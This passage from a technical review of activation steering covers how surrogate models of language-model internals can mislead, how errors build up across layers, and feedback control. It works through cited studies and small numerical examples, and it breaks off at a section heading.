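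In one test, the pruning procedure had to find a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The network had never learned this task, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units. By switching off the right combination of units, pruning can create a behaviour that the full network doesn't have.

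Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match the first name. During pruning, the two people were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits did this. When both people had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the full network was right 81% of the time. Someone relying on these circuits would also expect that changing Mia to Peter changes the pronoun, which is usually false for the full network.

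The pruning causes this problem because it searches directly for a set of units that gives the right answer. Arora and colleagues choose neurons by their influence in the full network, which makes an accidental match less likely. But fixing all other neurons at their averages is still a weak test, because the effects of two removed units can cancel. If one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, and a researcher might leave both out of the circuit. Pushing either one alone would then have a large effect that the circuit doesn't predict.

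In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build a stricter test into the decomposition itself. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original and train a second network to estimate which pieces matter at each token. The output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant pieces is weakened or removed. They can't try every combination, so they test random ones and ones that an optimizer picks to change the output as much as possible. In the example with 5 and −5, removing either unit alone would change the output, so both would count as important.

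Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 205 of some 10,000 pieces in use mattered at each token, and randomly weakening the rest raised the prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The optimizer did far more harm when it searched for the worst combination, with a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They don't consider complete robustness necessary, and a strong enough optimizer can add up many tiny, irrelevant effects until they break even a faithful description. Their test only weakens or removes parts of the network, whereas steering often pushes activations beyond their normal range.

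## What observation and intervention can reveal

A lookup table and a two-step computation can both match a network's recorded outputs, and more records of the same kind won't show which one the network uses. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) gives the formal definition from system identification, under which a model is identifiable if every other setting of its parameters produces different input–output behaviour.

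Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. It multiplies by 6 overall whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 3 and b = 2, so no input can distinguish the two cases. Reading the activation between the steps would distinguish them, and so would adding 1 to that activation, which raises the output by b. Reading isn't always enough, though, as in the earlier network with two units that always agree.

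### Inputs that vary enough

Even an identifiable model needs suitable data. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to separate the rival models. Suppose we fit an output as ah₁ + bh₂, and let R be the average of hhᵀ over the data, where h is the vector (h₁, h₂). The condition is that, for some positive number c,

R ⪰ cI

This means the average squared activation is at least c along every direction. If h₁ and h₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the average squared activation is 1.99 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.01 along the direction in which they differ. A least-squares fit then needs about 200 times as much data to estimate a − b as precisely as a + b. Independent random pushes with a variance of 1 on each unit would cut that ratio to about 3.

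The full condition can be stricter than necessary. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) points out that an experiment only has to excite the parts of the system that are still uncertain. If two surrogates differ on a single feature, intervening on that feature is more useful than thousands of random interventions.

On ordinary text, a network's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ran 200 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions, depending on the layer. Activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so more text would probably raise the count. But those prompts would provide almost no evidence for fitting a surrogate along the other 4,000 or so directions.

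More varied text is also no substitute for pushes. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, simulated systems with two stable states, in which x changes at the rate

−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu

plus noise, where u is an outside input. When u is zero, b disappears from the equation, so systems with different values of b behave identically until someone applies an input. The researchers trained networks to predict these systems. Covering more states without any input left 1.94 times as much error in the predicted response as varying the input without the extra coverage. The simulation supplied exact rates of change, which no real recording does, so it demonstrates the principle and not the size of the benefit in practice.

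### Reading a value and changing it

Here, a quantity is observable if we can read it from the activations, and controllable if pushing on the activations can change it in the network's behaviour. Control theory defines the terms slightly differently. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), controllability is how strongly the input affects the internal state, and observability is how much that state affects the output.

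A network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows that a quantity can be observable without being controllable, and the reverse. It has three internal units and copies its input x to its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

We can read x perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ never changes the output. Because h₂ is zero on every input, we can read nothing from it, yet adding 1 to it raises the output by 2. Only h₃ both encodes x and affects the output.

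The unit h₂ also shows why we can't ignore directions that vary little on ordinary text. It varies the least of any unit in this network, but changing it has the largest effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the little-used directions in Llama "semantically inert", but their count measures how much the activations vary, not the effect of changing them.

In real networks, the difference between reading and steering is usually one of degree. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions

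w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and Σ describes how the activations vary within each group. A large λ gives the usual difference-in-means vector. A small λ gives a probe, a direction for detecting the concept, which avoids noisy activations.

Suppose Δμ is (1, 1), and the second number has nine times the variance of the first within each group. The best probe points along (1, 0.11), because the first number distinguishes the groups more reliably. If later layers add the two numbers, a push of length 1 along the probe raises the sum by 1.10, while the same push along Δμ raises it by 1.41.

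Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma networks with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared pushes that had the same side effect, measured by KL divergence on unrelated sentences, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the network more. The best probe was never the best steering direction at the main layer, and directions closer to the difference in means steered better. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, network and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

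Sometimes a readable signal gives no useful control. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a signal that predicts whether the network will answer correctly. Seven methods of steering with this signal, three of which used trained adapters, changed the network's outputs, but not as intended. The evaluations were small, so a better steering direction may exist.

### Where a network's language can be changed

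Two studies of language identity show the same difference between observation and intervention across layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that a text's language could be recovered from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered the instruction-tuned version of the model from English to Chinese and found that this worked best in layers 4 to 6 and 11 to 16.

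In Srivastav's more detailed results for Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, pushes towards Chinese had little effect in the early layers and at layer 12, but worked well in layers 17 to 23. Pushes towards Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and pushes from Spanish back to English worked in layers 12 to 17. A surrogate that treated "language" as one quantity with one gain at each layer would get several of these results wrong.

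Pushing along the language direction controlled the output language at the right layers. A strong push at layer 18 made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. Removing the direction in the early and middle layers left a Chinese reply as Chinese as before. Only removal at the last layer had a large effect, reducing the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. Other directions probably carry the same information, so a direction can be sufficient to change the language without being necessary for it.

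Srivastav chose the direction at each layer by how well it separated the two languages. This measures how well the language can be read from the activations, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a direction chosen this way may not be the best one for steering. The resistance at layer 12 could therefore come from the chosen direction rather than the layer itself.

### Different pushes with the same effect

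Suppose an output depends on two activations as h₁ + 2h₂. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises the output by 1, and so does adding (−1, 1), although the two vectors point in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.71). Their difference, (−2, 1), has no effect on this output, so we can add any multiple of it to a steering vector without changing that vector's effect on the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath proved the general version for the linear approximation. If J is the Jacobian from the activations to the output scores and Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to the classifier scores. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar scores,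 even for sentiment in Llama, where their cosine similarity was −0.54. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

The vectors had the same effect on the trait but changed the network's outputs differently. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of matched size, the next-token scores moved by a further 54% to 105% of the distance that steering had already moved them. Someone choosing between such vectors should therefore compare their off-target effects.

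Two interventions can also produce the same answer by changing different parts of the computation. For example, a network might have a stored running total of 3 and be about to add 2. If we change the stored total to 4, the network answers 6, and it would answer 7 if the next step were to add 3 instead. If we only make the answer "6" more likely, the network also answers 6, but it might still answer 6 if the next step were to add 3.

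*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this distinction on language models trained to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. The researchers edited the internal representation of the written state along 16 directions without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. Random edits of the same kind produced this result about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

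They then steered the network with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In the first version, it produced the target state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% from editing the state. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the state. Later layers might convert the vector into a change of state, or a second copy of the state might exist elsewhere. The success rate can't show that steering rewrote the stored value, so a surrogate that assumes it did may fail if the next step is different.

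### A push through a dormant pathway

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Researchers often patch along a single direction v of length 1:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Here h′ comes from the other prompt. Makelov and colleagues show that the answer can change to suit that prompt even when the network does not store the relevant information along v.

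In their three-unit network, an input of 1 gives units (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If v points equally along h₁ and h₂, patching along v from the second input into the first adds (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the input. But h₃, which normally carries the signal, is unchanged. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch transferred it to h₂, which is normally dormant but can affect the output.

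They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The network reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then stops before saying whom John gives a bottle of milk to. The correct next word is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had published a circuit for this task in 2023, in which attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name and the MLP block in layer 8 has no significant role. A surrogate built from this circuit would leave that block out.

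Ordinary inputs support this choice. When Makelov and colleagues replaced all of the block's activations with those from a prompt with the names in the opposite order, the network's preference for the right name rose by 8%. It should have fallen if the block carried the position. But when they patched one trained direction inside the block, the preference fell by 47%. The circuit predicts no effect from either change, which is roughly right for the natural activations but far off for the altered ones.

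Much of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores. Patching along the direction without this disconnected part reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream instead reduced the preference by 141% on average, which reversed it, and removing the disconnected part made little difference (128%).

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the right direction to patch. But its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

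This counterexample depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we first scale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives the full 5, but so does the illusory direction. This network has a single output, so every direction has the same remainder after scaling, and the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. The test is more informative in a real MLP block, which has hundreds of outputs.

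Wu and colleagues also note that the patch in GPT-2's MLP block changed the network's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the job, so a consistent shift of nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Measuring the shift in preference is more useful for steering, since people often combine pushes.

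The two groups disagree most about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units, and expect them to be common. An unusual activation is also not always a sign of trouble. Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, yet the patch works for the right reason. But neither side's argument would justify using a surrogate fitted only to data where h₂ is constant to predict what happens when h₂ changes.

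### Faithful to which interventions?

It makes little sense to call a surrogate faithful without saying what someone intends to do with it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. For every intervention in the set, the predicted change in an output must satisfy

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

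In the earlier example of a score that changes by 2ε + 5ε², a surrogate that predicts 2ε has an error of 5ε². With a tolerance of 0.05, the surrogate is faithful only for pushes of up to 0.1 in either direction.

They add a second condition, that training must have prepared the network for the altered states. They trained their language model on text with words masked out, so it meets this condition for missing words. Most networks haven't been trained to handle large steering pushes, so researchers have to measure how the network responds at the strengths they plan to use.

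The set may also need to include combinations of interventions. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, study systems in which effects cancel. Suppose raising A by 1 lowers C by 2 directly, but also raises B by 1, which raises C by 2. Raising A alone leaves C unchanged, so a surrogate without any link from A to C passes the test. If we hold B fixed and raise A by 1, C falls by 2. Steering at several layers can accidentally disrupt this kind of cancellation.

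### A validation procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a surrogate that someone wants to use for steering:

1. Before testing, write down the layers, directions, strengths and kinds of prompt the surrogate is for, and how large an error is acceptable.
2. Keep back whole groups of prompts, not just random examples from the same group. Wu and colleagues criticize an experiment that trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts, which shows nothing about any other fact.
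3. Keep back whole types of intervention too. If small random pushes were used for fitting, test on steering vectors, swaps, removals and pushes at two layers at once.
4. Vary the strength and the sign, and compare the predicted size of each change with the real one, which gain-curve tests and transcoder ablation tests based on rank correlation don't do. Include the strengths intended for use, but don't rely on extreme ones. Once units saturate, rival surrogates may all predict the same output.
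5. Compare each push with random directions of equal length, and with steering vectors for other concepts. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Qwen's vector for putting verbs into the past tense had 54% of the reference effect and a random direction had 17%, which looks specific. But three other structured directions of the same length had 61% to 67%.
6. Measure outputs that should stay the same. Srivastav's pushes at Qwen's last layer produced almost entirely Chinese text, but much of it was repetition. KL divergence on neutral text is a useful general check, though Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal divergence there needn't mean equal damage on a particular task.
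7. State where the surrogate may not be used, including every condition that failed and every condition nobody tested.

The final statement can be as short as a report that a surrogate predicts the change in a refusal score to within 20% for single-turn English questions and pushes at layer 18, in either direction, of up to 0.3 times the activation length. The researcher might add that the surrogate should not be used for larger pushes, where the error exceeded the limit, or for other languages, long conversations or pushes at several layers, which nobody has tested.

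## How surrogate error becomes steering error

A surrogate that is accurate over one layer can still predict the network's output badly. Its errors pass through all the later layers, which may shrink or enlarge them, and each of those layers adds a new error.

### How errors build up

Let δₖ be the real change that a push has caused in the activations just before layer k, and let sₖ be the surrogate's prediction of that change. The error is eₖ = δₖ − sₖ. The real layer receives δₖ where the surrogate has sₖ, and it turns this difference into roughly Aₖeₖ, where Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian. The surrogate would also respond differently from the real layer if both received sₖ. This gap is its new mistake, mₖ. Adding the two gives

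eₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖeₖ + mₖ

A researcher who adds a push at layer 1 knows its size, so e₁ = 0. After three layers,

e₄ ≈ A₃A₂m₁ + A₃m₂ + m₃

Suppose every layer adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. After 10 layers, the total error is 1.0 if the layers pass errors on unchanged, 2.6 if each layer enlarges them by 20%, and 0.45 if each layer shrinks them by 20%. In a transformer, the residual stream carries every error forward, so an error shrinks only if the attention and MLP blocks happen to cancel part of it. If the errors are in unrelated directions and the layers pass them on unchanged, ten of them add up to only about 0.32.

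Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they all point the same way. Suppose a surrogate has a gain of 1.00 at every layer and the real gain is 1.05. A researcher who wants a change of 1 after twenty layers adds a push of 1, but the real change is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65, even though a test over any single layer would have shown an error of less than 5%. The recursion gives the same error of 1.65, with 1.00 from the new mistakes of 0.05 at each layer and 0.65 from the growth of earlier mistakes. If the real gain were 0.95, only 36% of the intended change would arrive.

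One trial on the real network is enough to fix this error. The researcher sees a change of 2.65 and divides the push by 2.65. Nettasinghe and Joseph similarly used their surrogate only for the relative sizes of the pushes and found the overall strength by trial.

Dividing works exactly only if the network responds linearly. Even a surrogate that uses the exact Jacobian makes new mistakes, because it leaves out curvature. These mistakes have a limit of the form

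‖mₖ‖ ≤ ½Lₖ‖sₖ‖²

where Lₖ limits how quickly the layer's Jacobian changes as the activations move. With Lₖ = 0.2, a push of length 1 has an error of at most 0.1, or 10% of the push. A push of length 3 can have an error of 0.9, or 30%. Tripling the push therefore triples the possible error as a share of the push, and this happens at every layer before the errors start to accumulate.

### A bound for steering with feedback

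Skifstad and colleagues turn a recursion of this kind into a limit on how far steered activations can stray from a planned path. Their controller measures the activations at each layer and adjusts the push. The planned path z̄ₖ consists of the average activations at each layer for prompts with the wanted property. If dₖ is the deviation from this path and the controller adds −Kₖdₖ, then

dₖ₊₁ = Âₖdₖ + rₖ − εₖ, where Âₖ = Aₖ − Kₖ

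The remainder rₖ is the effect of curvature, and its length is at most ½Lₖ‖dₖ‖². The term εₖ is needed because the network would not follow the planned path by itself. Suppose a layer squares its input, and two prompts give it 1 and 3. The average input is 2, which the layer turns into 4, but the average output is 5. The next point on the path is therefore 1 higher than what the layer produces from the average input.

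Applying the recursion from the first layer onwards gives the bound:

‖dₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ ‖d₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖dᵢ‖²)

The sum runs over the layers i from 1 to k − 1. Φₖ,ⱼ is the product of the matrices Â from layer j to layer k − 1, or the identity matrix if j = k. It measures how much of an earlier deviation remains at layer k. A corollary gives a similar bound for the concept score, which counts only the part of each error that affects the score.

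A case with one number per layer illustrates the bound. Let Â = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.2 at every layer. If the deviation is 1, the next layer's deviation is at most 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.95, and the bound keeps falling towards 0.29 over later layers. If the deviation is 2, the bound for the next layer is 1.6 + 0.05 + 0.4 = 2.05, and it keeps growing. Above a deviation of 1.71, the squared term outweighs the controller's correction, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement, although the real deviation may still shrink.

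The proof assumes that every layer is twice differentiable. This is true of layers with smooth activation functions such as Swish but not of layers with ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The proof also assumes that the limit on curvature holds for all the deviations that occur, and that the controller responds to the whole deviation. The controller used for steering measures the deviation only along the concept direction, so the bound doesn't directly cover it.

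The constants Lₖ are also estimates. Skifstad and colleagues ran their controller on sampled prompts, calculated 2‖rₖ‖/‖dₖ‖² at each layer, and used the largest value. With these constants, the real error on Gemma-2-2B stayed below the bound at every layer in 10 test runs, and they found the same on two other networks. But the largest value in a sample can be lower than the largest value possible, so the error on a new prompt could exceed the bound. They mention statistical methods that would probably overestimate the constants, which would be safer, but they didn't use them.

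Other tests used prompts unlike the ones the path came from. In one, the controller had to follow a path for computer code starting from a Japanese prompt. In another, the prompts were jailbreak attempts. The linearization error increased and the bound became looser, but the actual tracking stayed stable. On these prompts, the bound was too pessimistic to be much help in predicting how well the controller would do.

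### Wrong gains and missing outputs

An error in the overall size of a push is easier to correct than an error in its distribution over the layers. Suppose a surrogate gives two layers gains of 3 and 1 on a concept score, and the real gains are 2 and 2. For a target of 1, the minimum-energy plan from the section on small linear models is

(3, 1) / (3² + 1²) = (0.3, 0.1)

In the real network, this plan raises the score by 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so it falls 20% short. Suppose the network also has an output with gains of 1 and 5 that the surrogate leaves out. The plan moves that output by 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, as much as it moves the intended one.

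The researcher would probably notice the shortfall and scale the plan up to (0.375, 0.125). The score then reaches its target, and the other output moves by 1.0. Because the plan is based on the wrong gains, its energy is 0.156, a quarter more than the 0.125 of the best plan under the real gains.

Even a surrogate that is perfectly accurate about its target can lead to a harmful push. With the correct gains, the minimum-energy plan is (0.25, 0.25), which moves the other output by 1.5, more than before. The surrogate's earlier error had happened to keep the push away from the layer that affects the other output most. Finding the plan (0.625, −0.125), which raises the score by 1 and leaves the other output unchanged, requires a surrogate that includes both outputs. This plan uses more than three times the energy of the (0.25, 0.25) plan.

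### Why optimization seeks out mistakes

In the example, the surrogate overestimated the effect of pushing on the first layer, and the plan put three times as much push there as in the second. This is a general problem because an optimizer selects pushes with a large predicted effect, and the prediction can be large either because the real effect is large or because the surrogate overestimates it.

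Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted gain is enough to cause the problem. Suppose every candidate direction has a real gain of 1, and the surrogate's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest predicted gain averages about 1.46 among 10 candidates and about 1.97 among 1,000, although the chosen candidate's real gain is 1 in both cases.

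The effect is stronger when the optimizer can combine thousands of activations freely. Let g be the vector of real gains for 4,096 activations, with length 1, and suppose the surrogate's estimate of each gain has an independent error of about 1/64. The surrogate's prediction for a push along g, the best direction, is off by only about 1.6%. But the 4,096 errors together form a vector as long as g, and the direction with the largest predicted effect is the sum of the two. A push of length 1 in that direction has a predicted effect of 1.41 and a real effect of 0.71, so when the surrogate is used to choose the direction, it overestimates the effect by a factor of two.

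This may partly explain why the surrogate in the visual-cortex experiments was less accurate on the synthetic images, which the researchers had used it to design.

Restricting the search reduces the steering error. If the optimizer may use only 32 directions, and g lies within them, the error vector has a length of about 0.09 and the push loses less than 1% of its effect. This is a reason to use small surrogates besides their needing less compute, but it depends on choosing the 32 directions well. Testing the surrogate on random pushes would not reveal the problem, so the researcher has to measure the optimized push itself in the real network.

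### Measured errors in a replacement model

The earlier comparison between a local replacement model and the real network under the same perturbations shows how errors build up in practice. The researchers perturbed their 18-layer research network along random directions, along the directions that features read from, and by changing a feature in an earlier layer. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic. Random directions may fall where the network does little, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions that features read from.

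The cosine similarity of about 0.8 and the normalized squared error of about 0.4 given earlier describe the first layer after the perturbation. With the largest dictionary, the similarity there ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. Over more layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, but the predicted size could become wrong by a very large factor. A prediction with the right direction but twice the right size has a normalized squared error of 1, the same as predicting no change. At three times the right size, the error is 4, although the cosine similarity is still 1.

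Larger dictionaries made both problems worse, though they worsened the direction problem only slightly. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error than cross-layer ones after one layer, but in the largest models the per-layer transcoders' errors accumulated slightly faster after several layers. This may be because a cross-layer feature can reach a distant layer directly, with fewer intermediate steps where errors can arise.

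Normalization, which the developers suspect is the cause, could explain the errors in size. A large push increases the divisor in the real network, but the local model keeps the old one. Suppose the unsteered stream has length 1, a push p is perpendicular to it, and each layer adds 0.3 times the normalized push. With the divisor fixed, every layer multiplies the push by 1.3, so a push of 0.5 grows to 6.9 after 10 layers. With the real divisor, √(1 + p²), no layer can add more than 0.3, and the push reaches only 2.7. The local model predicts the direction correctly but overestimates the size by a factor of more than 2.5.

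Many interventions based on attribution graphs have succeeded, but they were less demanding than the tests behind these results. The developers usually changed groups of related features and checked only the direction of the effect. They also tried intervening at several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. An answer changes whenever one token's score overtakes another's, so if the gap is 3 and the graph predicts a shift of 9 but the real shift is 4, the answer still changes as predicted. The developers report that the local model predicts a perturbation's effects reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

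### Pushes that the network absorbs

All of these errors can occur near the activations used to build the surrogate. Steering often moves the network further from those activations, where its response may have a different shape. Suppose the network does not respond to pushes smaller than 1 and responds to larger ones with 3 × (push − 1). A surrogate fitted with tiny pushes has a gain of 0. One fitted with pushes of size 2, where the response is 3, has a gain of 1.5. It predicts responses of 1.5 to a push of 1 and 6 to a push of 4, but the real responses are 0 and 9. Rescaling the surrogate can make it right for only one size of push above 1.

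Theory offers a reason for this flat region. With concepts in superposition, each active one leaves small traces along the directions of others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress small traces and let strong signals through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, whose rotation experiments found such a flat region in six networks, also tested whether this suppression treats concept directions differently. Let a₁ and a₂ be the push sizes at which two directions, each used alone, produce a set response. They modelled a mixture with parts x₁ and x₂ as reaching the same response when

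(x₁/a₁)ᵖ + (x₂/a₂)ᵖ = 1

When p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, as a linear surrogate predicts if the responses to the two directions are perpendicular. For difference-in-means directions, p was about 2.3, and for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B it was 2.40. Random directions gave values near 2.

For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be about 5% longer than a push along either one to have the same effect. A surrogate that missed this difference would make only a small error. If the same rule held for mixtures of 100 directions, the difference would be 35%, so it could matter for pushes that combine many concepts. Differences in sensitivity between single directions are much larger. In measurements of the change in output probabilities, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

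### Basins and barriers

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* maps the flat regions in more detail. The researchers moved an activation around a circle, passed each point through several layers, and measured how far the result moved per degree of rotation. Natural activations lay in basins where the result moved little, and two natural activations usually had a barrier between them where it changed quickly. Artificial activations with the same means and covariances mostly shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance.

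In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers found one basin for refusals and another for compliant answers. Moving only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin was enough to make the network refuse a harmless question. Most of the tokens that followed also fell into the refusal basin, because the text already generated keeps the network there. A surrogate that treats each token's push as separate would miss this effect.

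If steering moves activations from one basin to another, it can fail by stopping short of the new basin or by going past it. To test this, the researchers steered Llama from English to Chinese and chose a strength for each token that would place it at the bottom of the next basin. They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 tokens, and with an "oracle" that tried different strengths and kept the best one for each token. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the most likely next token was Chinese in these shares of cases:

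| Method | Chinese tokens | Non-Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed strength, tuned | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Strength set by the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Locating the basin helped, but ordinary tuning gave most of the improvement. On Wikipedia text, from which the tuning examples came, the basin method raised the result only from 68.1% to 69.1%, while the oracle reached 79.1%. The basins are therefore real enough to help choose a strength, but most of the remaining failures on Wikipedia must have some other cause. The oracle failed mainly on tokens in the middle of a word, where no strength worked.

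### Straight pushes and curved activations

A push can also leave the fitted region because natural activations lie along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a ring in the order of the week. Averages for ages and letters of the alphabet lie along open curves. Researchers call such curves, and similar surfaces, manifolds.

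A steering vector from Monday to Thursday goes straight across the ring. If the ring is a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of this path is only 0.22 from the centre. Natural activations for this task never occur there, so a surrogate fitted to them has no data in that region.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared moving between them along the curve with moving in a straight line, replacing the real activation with each of 50 points along each path. On the curved path, the network's answer moved steadily from one day to the next. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. They also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those the network produces without intervention, and summed the differences along each path. The total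 for weekdays was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Over the four tasks, the straight path's total was 2.8 times as large on average.

The length of a straight push also predicted its effect poorly. For activations representing ages, the straight-line distance between two activations had a correlation of only 0.36 with the distance between the corresponding outputs, compared with 0.999 for the distance along the curve.

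A reverse test started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent towards the fitted curve, which explained more of their shape than of a straight path's (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages). The search didn't use the curve as a target, so this is good evidence that the curve matters to the network's behaviour and isn't just a product of the fitting method, although the match for ages is far from complete.

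The same thing happened in a small network trained to predict video of a car climbing a hill. Steering the network along a straight path between two car positions produced a blurred car halfway, which then jumped to its destination. The car moved smoothly when the steering followed the curve.

The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curve's only advantage is in between. A straight push is enough for a complete change from Monday to Thursday if the required length is known. The curve matters more for partial changes, or when the right length is uncertain. It is easier to fit when the concepts have a known order, as days and ages do, but nobody knows in advance what curve, if any, connects an honest answer to a dishonest one.

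### Later layers that compensate

Removing something from a network can have less effect than a surrogate predicts because later layers compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* cites earlier findings of it as evidence of error correction.

Suppose a component adds its activation, a, to the output. A backup component in a later layer adds 0.75 × (4 − a) if a is below 4, and nothing otherwise. On ordinary prompts a stays near 5, so the backup adds nothing. An attribution graph would leave it out, and a Jacobian would give the main component a gain of exactly 1. When a = 5, both would predict that removing the main component lowers the output by 5. But removing it sets a to 0, so the backup adds 3 and the output falls by only 2.

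To bring the output to 0, the researcher would have to set the component to −12, or −2.4 times its original activation. Self-repair may therefore be another reason experiments with attribution graphs often need negative multiples. The developers of the replacement model also note that inactive components could dampen an intervention in this way.

A surrogate can represent self-repair only if its data include cases where the backup is active. A transcoder may have learned a feature for the backup from other prompts, and the local replacement model lets that feature switch on. But if the backup works by redirecting attention, the local replacement model can't represent it, because its attention weights are fixed.

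Researchers can measure self-repair by removing the component in two separate runs. In the first, they hold the outputs of all later blocks at their original values, and in the second, they let those blocks respond. In the example, the output falls by 5 in the first run and by 2 in the second, so the later layers made up for 3 of the 5. The same comparison works for a steering vector. A smaller effect in the second run means the later layers are counteracting the vector, and a larger effect means they are amplifying it.

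## Correcting model error with feedback

In the earlier example, a surrogate that underestimated each layer's gain by 0.05 turned an intended change of 1 into 2.65 after twenty layers. A controller that measured the change after each layer could have removed the excess. The first layer turns 1 into 1.05, the controller subtracts 0.05, and the next layer starts from 1 again. The change never exceeds 1.05, even though the surrogate still underestimates each layer's gain by 0.05.

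Correcting errors with feedback is called closed-loop control. A thermostat does this by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating. Open-loop control applies a plan made in advance whatever happens, like a heater on a timer. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector is also open-loop.

### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

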